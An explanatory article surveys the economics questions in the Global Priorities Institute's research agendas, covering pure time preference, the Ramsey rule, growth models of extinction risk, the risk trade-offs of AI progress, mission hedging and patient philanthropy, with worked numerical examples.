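# The economics in the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, 2019 to 2020

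## What the Global Priorities Institute asked economists to study

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, open from 2018 until July 2025. Its philosophers and economists studied what someone with limited resources should do if the aim is to do the most good, which they called global priorities research. The institute grew out of effective altruism, a movement of donors, charities and researchers who try to put money and careers where they will help most. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in that movement, made about 1,000 grants worth more than $1.1 billion between 2012 and October 2020, but academics had yet to explore many of the movement's ideas.

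The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) published research agendas for academics, above all in economics and philosophy, who might join it or work with it from outside. The first, *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019), set out groups of questions with reading for each group. Two philosophers, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, wrote it with two economists, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Philip Trammell. Twenty months later, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) revised the list in version 2.1, with nine research contributors. Both teams defended few answers to the questions they listed. The 2020 team also warned that all the entries were relatively broad themes, and that researchers would first have to find a question small enough for a single paper.

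### Three ideas behind the questions

Both teams used "longtermism" to mean the view that today's actions differ in value mainly through their effects on the very long-term future. Two premises lead towards this view. The first is that all of an action's effects count, including the indirect ones. A school deworming programme, for example, may change local politics, population size and economic growth as well as the health of the treated children. The second is that a benefit of a given size counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs. If humanity could last for a very long time, most of the effects that count may then be in the far future.

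Economists often reject the second premise. They use a rate of pure time preference, written ρ, to give welfare less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a unit of welfare a century from now has about 37 per cent of the weight of a unit today, and a unit five centuries from now has less than 1 per cent. At a rate of zero, both keep their full weight. Someone with no pure time preference can still discount future money because future people will be richer.

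In 2019 Greaves and colleagues treated the case for a zero rate as important to longtermism and asked what further work could add to the large literature on both sides. In 2020 they included the zero rate in the opening statement of their approach. They also expanded their explanation of why mainstream economists disagree with longtermists. In 2019 the explanation was that economists think the far future is too hard to influence directly, and so promote growth. In 2020 they added that a positive discount rate makes the far future relatively unimportant.

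An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Greaves and colleagues offered economists a version based on growth theory, in which a catastrophic risk is existential to the extent that it threatens a large and permanent negative shock to the later growth path. On this definition, a war that halves world output for a decade is a catastrophe but not an existential one if growth then returns to its old path, because the loss is not permanent. The definition makes "existential" a matter of degree, with extinction as the limiting case, and Greaves and colleagues asked how best to model the size of the permanent loss.

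The 2020 version does not include that question. Its closest equivalent is about the "value of a statistical civilisation". The term is modelled on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death. If people would each pay $100 to lower that risk by one in 100,000, the implied value of a life is $10 million. The same calculation for civilisation would start from what a society should pay for a small cut in the chance of extinction. Greaves and colleagues asked whether this value is positive or negative, as well as how large it is, because on some views the future may contain more bad than good.

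### From tags to headings

*A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves and MacAskill, December 2017) was the starting point. It was written largely from inside effective altruism, and it gave GPI the mission of getting the movement's core tenets accepted throughout academia. It sorted questions into three groups: the choice of causes, issues that cut across causes, and how far effective altruism should govern a person's life or an organisation's decisions. Economics had a small place in the second group. Under the name "altruistic economics", the agenda suggested working out what happens in standard theory if every individual is perfectly altruistic. By 2019 the mission had become foundational research on how to do good, and longtermism had become the institute's main focus.

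Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 version of GPI's research agenda had a chapter for economists, and GPI issued a separate economics agenda only in November 2024. Both earlier versions have two main parts, one on longtermism and one on general problems of setting priorities, each with eight sections. The 2019 version mixed economics and philosophy questions within these sections, so an economist had to read the whole list to find something to work on. Almost every question carried a tag in capitals, such as "ECON - DISCOUNTING" or "PHIL - POPULATION ETHICS", and many had both kinds of tag.

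In 2020 the authors kept the tags and added headings for philosophy, economics and interdisciplinary questions. The division is less regular than that suggests. Only seven of the sixteen sections have all three headings, and four have no economics heading at all, among them the sections on moral uncertainty and on decision theory. The other twelve contain 48 entries under "Economics". Four sections changed enough to need new titles that show where the interest had moved:

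| Section | February 2019 | October 2020 | Entries, 2019 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Economic indices for longtermists | Economic growth, population growth and inequality | 3 and 10 |
| 1.8 | Longtermist status of interventions that score highly on short-term metrics | Forecasting the long-term future | 3 and 11 |
| 2.3 | Discounting | Optimal timing and discounting | 10 and 9 |
| 2.8 | Individual vs institutional actors | Institutions | 5 and 9 |

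In 2019, section 1.6 was about measurement. Governments judge policies by their effect on output, and Greaves and colleagues asked how well output tracks the long-term prospects of civilisation, and whether another index would track them better. The 2020 version kept two of the section's three original questions and added others about whether growth needs a growing population, whether inequality slows it, and what the cheapest way to speed it up might be. The dangers of growth now came up mainly in section 1.3, on catastrophic risk, which in both versions included a question about building such dangers into growth models.

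The change to section 2.3 was smaller. In 2019 the question was how to construct a long-term discount schedule in light of existential risks. In 2020 it was how a patient philanthropist, meaning a donor who gives future welfare the same weight as present welfare, should spend her money given those risks. Economists could therefore answer the new question with a spending plan instead of a set of rates.

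The old section 1.8 dealt with the possibility that the best ways to help people now, such as effective poverty programmes, are also the best for the far future. One of its questions moved to section 1.1. The new section took on a harder objection to longtermism: if nobody can predict the long-run effects of an action, its short-term effects may determine its expected value. This gave economists a practical problem, because a forecaster can be paid for accuracy about next year but may not live to see whether a forecast about the next century comes true. Greaves and colleagues asked whether some payment scheme could solve this. They also pointed out that standard time-series models often give very simple predictions when extended far into the future, and asked whether such predictions are still useful.

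### Hedging, coordination and control

Much of the economics in both versions has little to do with extinction or growth. Some of it is finance, such as mission hedging, the practice of buying assets that pay off when a donor's cause most needs money. A donor who wants to fund low-carbon energy might buy shares in oil companies. If large new oil reserves turn up and fossil fuels become more profitable, the environmental problem gets worse, but the donor has more money to spend on it.

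The Global Priorities Institute asked whether donors without a fixed cause could choose investments based on when their money would do the most good. Such a donor may think that money does more good when markets are down. An asset's market beta, which measures how strongly its return moves with the market, could then be used to estimate its "philanthropic beta", the link between the asset's value and the ease of doing good. The institute also suggested a "charitable discount rate swap", in which a donor would pay out if opportunities to do good became expensive faster than expected, for example because someone developed a vaccine early, and would receive money if they became expensive more slowly.

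Another group of questions came from game theory. Suppose two donors agree on the best charity but disagree about the second best. Each would like the other to fund the best one in full, so that their own money can go to their second choice. Each therefore has a reason to misstate what they believe or plan. In its agendas, the institute asked for mechanisms that would give donors a reason to be honest. It also asked whether altruists with different moral views could all benefit from trading with one another.

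The questions on governance reflect the same worry about other people's aims. Delaying an irreversible decision until better information arrives is usually sensible, but when the delay spans generations, the people who have the information may not share the values of those who waited. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The institute asked when the present generation should defer to its successors, and whether any institution could bind those successors to the present generation's aims. In 2020 it also asked whether elections make democracies more short-sighted than other systems of government.

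### A complaint about the economics

A reading list for economists repeated a complaint that the economics parts of the agenda seemed to have been written by philosophers. GPI was short of economists at the time. It is unclear when the complaint was made or which version of the agenda it was about. It would easily fit the 2017 version, which two philosophers wrote. Half of the named authors of the 2019 version were economists, but the complaint has some basis there too. One question in that version was whether there is a fruitful notion of existential risk broader than extinction risk. This is conceptual analysis, but the question's only tag was "ECON - CATASTROPHIC RISK". The request for a rigorous statement of the case for longtermism also had an economics tag, for discounting.

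The 2020 revision partly met such a complaint, whether or not it was made in response to one. It dropped the question about the notion of existential risk, moved the request for a statement of longtermism under "Philosophy" and removed that request's economics tag. Several new questions took a form that an economist would recognise. One was how to divide a budget between preventing several possible catastrophes, softening their consequences and other social spending. Another was under what conditions a social planner, the imaginary decision-maker who maximises welfare in economic models, would put the far future first. The new contributors included an economist, Benjamin Tereick, and the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Christian Tarsney.

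Much of the agenda stayed the same, however. The questions on modelling altruism kept almost the same wording, and those on timing and hedging changed more in order than in content. Economists still had to turn most entries into a model or an empirical test before starting work. The 2020 introduction gives no reason for the new layout, which a larger team could well have produced without outside complaints.

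### Where artificial intelligence appears

AI was more prominent in the 2017 version than in either later one. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that effective altruists' work on existential risk had "a particular focus on AI", and named AI and novel pathogens as the main extinction risks the movement was trying to reduce. They also used AI to illustrate mission hedging, saying that someone who plans to give money to AI safety might found an AI company. By 2019, only the oil example remained. The most likely explanation is that AI had appeared mostly in descriptions of what effective altruists believed, and the later teams cut most of those.

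The questions in the 67-page 2019 version contain nine words about AI. Section 1.4 lists "machine intelligence" with brain emulation and atomically precise manufacturing as technologies that might create moral conflicts with very high stakes. Section 1.6 lists "artificial superintelligence", after nuclear accidents and engineered pandemics, as a danger that technology-driven growth might bring. The other five words are in an appendix on animal welfare, where Greaves and colleagues asked whether some forms of AI might be sentient. Otherwise AI appears only in the reading lists, which include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an informal piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether slower growth would improve the chances of safe AI.

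Both passages in the 2019 main text were gone by October 2020. Section 1.6 instead had a question about whether the world economy might shift to a much higher or much lower long-run growth rate, and whether rapid improvements in AI were a reason to expect the higher one. The question had its own tag, "Economics of artificial intelligence", and seven references, four of which support the part about AI. One of those four is to work by GPI's Trammell. The only other reference to AI in the questions of the sixteen main sections is in section 2.8, where a philosophy question about sharing the costs of controlling dangerous new technologies cites Allan Dafoe's research agenda on AI governance. *Superintelligence* remained on the reading list for section 1.4, although the question it related to was gone.

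For economists, AI had changed from a hazard that growth might create to a possible cause of faster growth. AI took up half of one of the 48 entries.

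## Does economic growth raise or lower the risk of extinction?

Technology makes people richer, but it has also given them nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses. In section 1.3 of GPI's agendas, Greaves and colleagues asked how to build such dangers into endogenous growth models, in which technical progress results from choices such as spending on research. In 2019 they cited one paper on this question, "Life and Growth" (2016), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In 2020 they added a working paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, and also asked whether extinction risk will fall as growth leads to more investment in safety.

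### Why richer people buy more safety

Jones's argument starts from the value of a year of life. A person who consumes c in a year gets utility u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η). The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people grow richer. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all.

Take η = 2 and ū = 5, so that u(c) = 5 − 1/c. At a consumption of 1, a year of life brings 4 units of utility, and a little extra consumption adds utility at a rate of 1 unit per unit consumed. The year is therefore worth 4 times a year's consumption. At a consumption of 2, the year brings 4.5 units of utility, and extra consumption adds only a quarter as much utility as before. The year is now worth 18 units of consumption, or 9 times a year's consumption. So someone whose income has doubled should be willing to give up a larger share of it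 to avoid the same risk of death.

In Jones's fuller model, inventors can work on ordinary goods or on technologies that save lives, and a richer society moves more of them to saving lives. Growth does no harm in itself, but it uses inventors who could work on safety. The rising share of spending on health fits this account, as does the sharp rise in research on alternative energy, an example from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). But health spending is weak evidence about extinction, because most of it protects the person or country that pays. Protection against extinction benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it.

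### A risk that rises and then falls

In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) applied the same reasoning to the survival of humanity. His model tracks the hazard rate h, the chance per year that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. It sets h = h̄ × C^ε / H^β, where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and h̄ is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the danger and how strongly safety lowers it. At first, people put most of their effort into consumption, and the hazard rate rises. As they grow richer, they shift towards safety, and with moderate parameters the hazard rate falls again, forming an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve.

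This fall in risk is not guaranteed. In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly. A critic in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* pointed out that the parameters ε and β can determine whether humanity survives in the model, even if everyone coordinates perfectly and gives future people full weight. There is little evidence about the size of either parameter.

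Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced this with a simpler model. Technology, A, grows at a constant rate g. A planner chooses x, the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, so that C = Ax, and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

h = h̄ × A^α × x^β, with α > 0 and β > 1.

Because α is positive, new technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, but the planner can change policy in response. Replacing x with C/A gives h = h̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β, so if β is greater than α, the hazard falls when society holds consumption constant and spends all further gains on safety. If β is no greater than α, only a collapse of consumption towards zero could lower the hazard, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner count that as another form of destruction.

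Even when β exceeds α, the planner may not want enough safety. Early on, people are poor and the planner gives up nothing, so the hazard rises at the rate αg. Once the future is valuable enough and extra consumption matters little enough, the planner starts to cut x. What happens next depends on η:

- If η is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, total risk is finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving for ever.
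- If η equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. This is too slow, because the yearly risks still add up to infinity, and catastrophe is certain.
- If η is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level, and catastrophe is again certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner used η = 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, with growth of 2 per cent, a discount rate of 2 per cent, α = 1 and β = 2. They chose the other parameters so that the hazard today is about 0.1 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. This result does not require the planner to have any special concern for the far future.

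However, safety requires people to give up most of what they could consume. With these parameters, the formulas for the very long run imply that consumption grows at 0.8 per cent a year while technology grows at 2 per cent. People still grow richer, but the share of potential consumption they keep falls by about 70 per cent each century. Even with sacrifices on this scale, the hazard takes about 170 years to halve.

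The revised model is also further from what GPI had asked for in one respect. Its technology grows at a fixed rate whatever people do, whereas in Aschenbrenner's earlier model people chose which technologies to develop.

### When faster progress is safer

Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and halves every century as technology advances. The yearly hazards over all future time add up to 0.001 × 100/ln 2, or about 0.144, so the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−0.144), about 87 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, and the hazard depends only on the level of technology, the hazard halves every 50 years and humanity spends half as long at each level. The total drops to 0.072 and the chance of survival rises to about 93 per cent. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year and catastrophe is eventually certain.

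This is the main argument for faster progress in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who call this kind of danger "state risk". The argument holds even if the hazard is still rising, as long as it later falls far enough. A leap forward may make the next few decades more dangerous, but it removes a stretch of risky years. In their central example, making ten years of progress overnight would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

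The gain from faster progress disappears if the danger comes from each new advance, which is called transition risk. A laboratory experiment with a new virus may carry the same risk whether it takes place this year or next. Doubling the speed of progress then doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays at 0.144. Jones made this assumption in the "Russian roulette" model of his 2016 paper, where each new technology carries its own risk of catastrophe. With η above 1, the planner in that model eventually stops developing new technology.

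Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both cases, and those beyond them, with an exponent ζ that measures how the yearly hazard responds to the speed of progress. For the example above, doubling the speed gives these results if policy does not respond:

| Yearly hazard at each technology level when progress is twice as fast | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (ζ = 0) | 93% |
| 41% higher (ζ = 0.5) | 90% |
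| Twice as high (ζ = 1) | 87% |
| Four times as high (ζ = 2) | 75% |

The planner's response can make speed look better than this table suggests, because the planner has reason to spend more on safety during a burst of dangerous research. That helps most when one safety measure covers many dangers. Monitoring waste water for new diseases, for example, protects against ten risky experiments as effectively as against one. Safety equipment that every laboratory must buy offers no such saving, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula favours measures that cover many dangers.

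In the abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead ask which growth rate minimises total risk. They answer that it is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. This framing is useful because real risk comes from a mixture of sources. Suppose that three-quarters of the total of 0.144 comes from technology that exists at each stage, and one-quarter from new advances with ζ = 2. The safest speed is then about 1.7 times the present one. If the shares are reversed, it is about 0.6 times the present one. Whether the model supports speeding up or slowing down therefore depends on the shares, which nobody has measured.

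All of this applies when everything accelerates at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple example of what can go wrong otherwise. If dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, as they might if they depended on slow negotiations between governments, total risk can go from finite to infinite, and the chance of survival from positive to zero.

### How much risk would AI growth justify?

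Artificial intelligence could bring very fast growth and might also cause human extinction. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when society should let AI continue its rapid progress and when it should stop it. He had earlier described two models in which a social planner makes that decision, in a lecture to Markus' Academy (2023), an online series at Princeton. In the simpler model, the decision depends heavily on η.

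Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. The planner can use it for some years and then stop for good, and cares about the life that people lead afterwards. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as 10 per cent more consumption is worth more than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. It stops being worthwhile when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the ratio starts at 6, the planner chooses as follows:

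| η | Years of AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone if η = 1 but stops after less than five years if η = 2, because a higher η means that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. At η = 1 utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth can make up for almost any risk. At η = 2 utility has a ceiling, and even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth from its starting level. With η = 2, a planner offered infinite wealth in a single gamble would therefore refuse any risk of extinction above about 14 per cent.

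Jones found an important exception when AI lengthens lives. If AI cures diseases, the gain can be measured in years of life, as can the loss from extinction, and extra years do not lose value as people grow richer. Someone who does not discount the future and whose life expectancy would double could accept a risk of up to 50 per cent, whatever the value of η. However, this calculation counts only people alive today. A longtermist would also count everyone who might live later, and doubling the length of present lives is a small gain compared with the loss of all those future lives.

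The same values imply heavy spending on safety. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person. Jones (2025) calculated in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that such a risk, spread over two decades, could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, his March 2025 draft put the cost of the American response to Covid-19 at about 4 per cent of GDP, for a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also found, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, that large safety spending is justified, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop transformative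 AI at all.

Actual spending is far below this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that about $100 million was spent specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, around a millionth of world output. They think this figure greatly understates all safety efforts, because it leaves out regulation and work done mainly for other reasons. In the early phase of their model, the best policy is to spend nothing. But if Jones is right, that phase is over, and the world is not yet spending as the model's planner would to bring the hazard down.

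Slowing AI down has a downside in these models too. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a powerful model in use from the danger of building a stronger one. A slowdown adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so it helps only if researchers use the time to learn how to make AI safer. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent. It falls to 8 per cent if a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its usual path of development with the spare capacity still going to safety. Under this plan, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The figures depend on safety research being productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

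### Will the dangerous period end?

Much of the case for putting extinction risk first depends on the danger being temporary. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examined this premise and argued that, across a range of assumptions, reducing the risk is worth less when the risk is higher, contrary to what people often assume, because a world in great danger has less of a future to save.

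If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 19 per cent adds only five years to that, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, cutting this century's risk to zero adds a hundred years. High risk today makes prevention enormously valuable only if the risk falls steeply later. If it falls from 20 per cent this century to 0.1 per cent in every later one, cutting this century's risk to 19 per cent adds a thousand years.

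According to a summary of his paper, Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument that the risk will fall, but he rejected it. In the 2020 model, producing consumption goods creates the risk, so a rich society can make itself safer by consuming less. Thorstad thought technological growth was the more plausible source of the worst risks, and if those risks don't come from consumption, the model gives little reason to expect them to fall.

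Trammell and Aschenbrenner replied that their revised model is robust to this criticism. The model does let technology raise the hazard directly, but the hazard eventually falls because β is assumed to exceed α, which means that safety spending can outpace the growing danger of technology. This assumption covers much of what Thorstad doubted. The revision shows that risk can fall even when technology is dangerous, but it does not show that risk will fall.

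In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, one participant objected that rival countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result. They argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting, but an arms race could meet both conditions.

Governments may not need to settle any of this before they act. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of present citizens, already supports spending much more than governments do now. Thorstad's argument concerns the value of the distant future, so it does little to weaken this case.

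### Is extinction the only lasting loss?

Even if the risk does fall, preventing extinction may not be the best use of money. In "Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?", Gustav Alexandrie, who contributed to the 2020 agenda, and the economist Maya Eden used standard population models to show that other interventions can also have lasting effects. These effects can be large enough to make the interventions at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction. This challenges the usual argument for giving extinction priority, which is that its effects last for ever.

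In the simplest case, the population grows at a fixed rate. If a programme saves 1 per cent of the people alive today, and those saved have children at the usual rate, every later generation is 1 per cent larger. This adds as many expected people as cutting the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point. If resources set a ceiling on population instead, the effect of saving lives fades as the population returns to the ceiling. But a permanent 1 per cent rise in the ceiling would again match the cut in extinction risk.

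A defender of the usual view can reply that few gains are permanent in this way. If later generations would have raised the ceiling anyway, raising it now only brings the benefit forward, whereas extinction is irreversible. This reply weakens the case for most ordinary programmes, but it does not show that extinction is the only exception. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that values, institutions and the distribution of power can also become locked in, so people today could shape the far future in ways other than preventing an existential catastrophe.

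## When should a donor spend, and how should the future be discounted?

A donor can spend money this year, invest it and give more later, or borrow against future income and give more now. In section 2.3 of GPI's 2020 agenda, Greaves and colleagues asked which of these she should do and how she should compare benefits that arrive at different times. Existing practice offers little guidance because it varies. Greaves and colleagues noted in 2019 that small donors usually give part of their income each year, universities and foundations often aim to last forever, and governments borrow. Governments have a reason to borrow, since social spending can raise later tax revenue and so repay much of its cost. It is harder to see why a small donor and a foundation with the same aims should time their giving differently.

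### Does later welfare count for less?

Comparing benefits over time starts with ρ, the rate of pure time preference. Hilary Greaves's *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017) surveyed the long dispute over whether public policy should use any rate above zero. The case for zero rests on impartiality, since when someone is born seems as irrelevant to the importance of their suffering as where they are born. Frank Ramsey, who founded the theory of optimal saving in 1928, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

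The best-known objection is that a zero rate would require people alive now to sacrifice too much. In a simple economy where capital always earns the same return, a planner with ρ = 0 saves a share 1/η of all income. That share is half if η is 2 and everything if η is 1, in which case nobody ever consumes anything. A defender can reply that morality does not require people to do whatever is best regardless of the sacrifice. The objection also matters less for a donor, who is deciding only about money she has already set aside.

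Some economists argue instead that a democratic government should respect its citizens' impatience. But that impatience is mostly about their own lives, and people not yet born cannot vote on how much their lives count.

A more promising argument for a positive rate starts from partiality. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, so perhaps a generation may put its children ahead of remote descendants. Andreas Mogensen examined this idea, "discounting for kinship", in *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?* (2019), where δ is the rate written ρ here. Derek Parfit had objected that concern for descendants should not shrink to zero, and that weak ties do not make it permissible to inflict grave harm. Mogensen replied to Parfit and identified several other limits to the argument, but argued that most of them do not apply when the whole world is deciding, as with climate change.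 The argument could therefore justify a positive rate in climate policy, but it offers little help to a donor who already gives to strangers abroad and wants to know whether people in future centuries count for less.

### The Ramsey rule

Even someone with ρ = 0 has a reason to discount money. Suppose that a person's consumption, c, grows at a rate g, and that an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η) to her. If she saves one unit at an interest rate r, she loses c^(−η) today. Next year she has 1 + r units, each worth [c(1 + g)]^(−η), and she divides their value by 1 + ρ because she is impatient. She has no reason to save more or less when the loss equals the gain:

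c^(−η) = (1 + r) × [c(1 + g)]^(−η) / (1 + ρ)

Cancelling c^(−η) and rearranging gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η. For small rates, this is very close to the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

People want interest on their savings because they are impatient (ρ) and because they expect to be richer when the money comes back (ηg).

If ρ = 2 per cent, η = 1 and g = 2 per cent, then r = 4 per cent. With continuous compounding, $1 million a century from now is worth about $18,000 today. Someone with no pure time preference would use a rate of 2 per cent and value it at about $135,000. Climate economists have disagreed by more than this. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set ρ at 0.1 per cent, to allow for the chance of extinction, which gave a rate of about 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus preferred a rate close to market returns, about 5.5 per cent. Climate damage of $1 million in a century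 is worth about $247,000 today at the lower rate and $4,000 at the higher one.

The ηg term applies only to benefits that take the form of consumption. Greaves and colleagues pointed out that discounting a cut in extinction risk needs some other basis. They also doubted that consumption tracks moral value closely, since consumption includes both pain relief and the products of inhumane farms.

### How a patient donor gains by waiting

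Market interest rates partly reflect other people's impatience, or pure time preference, so they should be higher than the rate at which extra consumption loses value. Greaves and colleagues asked whether donors without this preference should ordinarily save instead of giving now.

In the example, money invested at 4 per cent grows about 55-fold in a century. People are then richer, so each unit of money does only about 14 per cent as much good as it would today. The donor therefore does about 7.4 times (e²) as much good by waiting. The gain comes entirely from the 2 percentage points of interest that reflect impatience.

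But the donor may lose the money, or the opportunity to use it, before the century is over. The yearly chance of loss comes straight off the 2 per cent:

| Yearly chance of losing the money or the opportunity | Good done after a century's wait (giving today = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| 0.5% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 2.7 |
| 2% | 1.0 |
| 3% | 0.37 |

These results are sensitive to ρ, which nobody can observe directly. It is hard to infer from the return on shares because part of that return compensates investors for risk. If η were 1.5, a market rate of 4 per cent would imply a ρ of only 1 per cent, and the gain from waiting through a safe century would fall from 7.4 to 2.7.

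### Patient philanthropy

Trammell developed this idea furthest, concluding in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) that in most circumstances a patient donor should invest most of her resources. He gave an extreme illustration in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020). Suppose that global poverty disappears, and that in 279 years a fund can help only typical investors in rich countries. At 2 per cent growth a year, they will be 250 times richer than such investors are now, but a fund earning 4.4 per cent a year will have grown 165,000-fold. Trammell calculated that the fund would then do more good than the original sum would do for the world's poorest people today.

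The second number is 660 times the first. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, the result holds as long as today's investors are less than 660 times as rich as the poorest people. Trammell meant the example as a lower bound, not as a recommendation to give money to the rich, since future donors will probably find something better to fund. The argument fails if extra money eventually stops improving people's lives.

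He also had a rule for how fast patient donors should spend. If the good done rises with the logarithm of yearly spending, and the present is a typical time, they should as a group spend a share of their assets each year equal to the yearly chance of loss. The interest rate doesn't affect this share, because a higher rate makes later spending larger but each extra dollar of it less useful. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of loss, a $1 billion fund earning 4 per cent spends $10 million in its first year. If it survives for a century, it holds $20 billion and spends $200 million a year.

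With a 3 per cent chance of loss, the same fund spends only $30 million in its first year, even though waiting appears to be a mistake at that level of risk in the table. The results differ because the table assumes a gift too small to change how much good the next dollar does, while the spending rule covers all the money behind a cause, where each extra dollar does less good than the last.

In 2020 Trammell estimated that effective altruists were spending about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which he thought was a little high. But he also thought there was about a one in three chance that within five years he would wish he had recommended less saving.

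Trammell solves for a spending schedule, whereas MacAskill's working paper *When Should an Effective Altruist Donate?* (2019) weighs considerations such as what a donor may learn by waiting and whether she will still want to give. His approach is closer to an ordinary donor's situation. For a person in her thirties, a change of heart may well be a bigger risk than a market crash. A donor-advised fund, an account in which money grows tax-free until the donor picks a charity, removes part of this risk because she cannot take the money back for herself.

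### When other donors are in a hurry

Most causes have several donors, and some will respond to one donor's saving by spending more now. Suppose two donors fund the same charity, now and later, and savings earn no interest. The impatient donor has $160 and wants the charity to get $150 now and $50 later. The patient donor has $40 and wants an even split. If the patient donor saves her $40, the impatient donor spends $150 now and $10 later. If she spends it now, he spends $110 now and $50 later. Either way, the charity gets $150 now and $50 later. But if each donor has $100 and she saves all of hers, he can spend at most $100 now, so the charity gets the even split she wants.

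*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) studies how donors who differ in patience fund a shared good over an endless future. In the simplest cases, impatient donors pay for everything early on and patient donors pay for everything later. Impatient donors have a first-mover advantage because they can spend freely while someone else saves for the later years. Donors still benefit from being patient, and the benefit relative to budget is largest for a small patient donor surrounded by impatient ones, because the impatient donors leave the distant future almost unfunded.

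Trammell estimated that a patient donor would wait roughly fifty years before spending if they and a typically impatient donor started with equal funds for a narrow cause. For a fund meant to raise human consumption in general, he suggested perhaps a thousand years, and accepted that the fund would probably never reach that point. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a patient donor could instead promise to match what others spend in twenty years' time, which would give them a reason to slow down. In its 2017 agenda, the Global Priorities Institute had raised the possibility of trade between causes with different discount rates, in which donors to an urgent cause could use a patient cause's money now and repay it later.

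### Can a fund last for centuries?

American foundations must pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets a year. A foundation that pays out this minimum and earns 4 per cent a year shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size in a century. Charitable trusts and donor-advised funds have no such minimum, but in June 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill to impose payout requirements on donor-advised funds. In Trammell's model, a patient donor with a tiny share of a cause's money would give up almost her whole budget to avoid having to spend on an impatient donor's timetable.

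The timing of spending also matters to taxpayers, because American donors can usually deduct a gift in full today, even if the money doesn't reach a working charity until years later, and pay no tax on what it earns in the meantime. Galle put the investments of American foundations and similar bodies at about $1 trillion and asked what justifies public support for charities that restrict their own spending.

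A fund can also lose its money or drift from its values. After a quick look at long-lived foundations and religious orders, Trammell put the chance of this at 0.5 per cent a year, which gives such an institution a 61 per cent chance of lasting a century. He called the figure very tentative, and it may be too low, because institutions that failed early are easy to overlook. The risk may also grow as a fund gets richer. Islamic charitable endowments, or waqfs, came to own more than a tenth of some economies before they were lost to expropriation and war. One American left a trust that was to pay his descendants in a thousand years. His children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would take over the world, and the judge awarded them the money.

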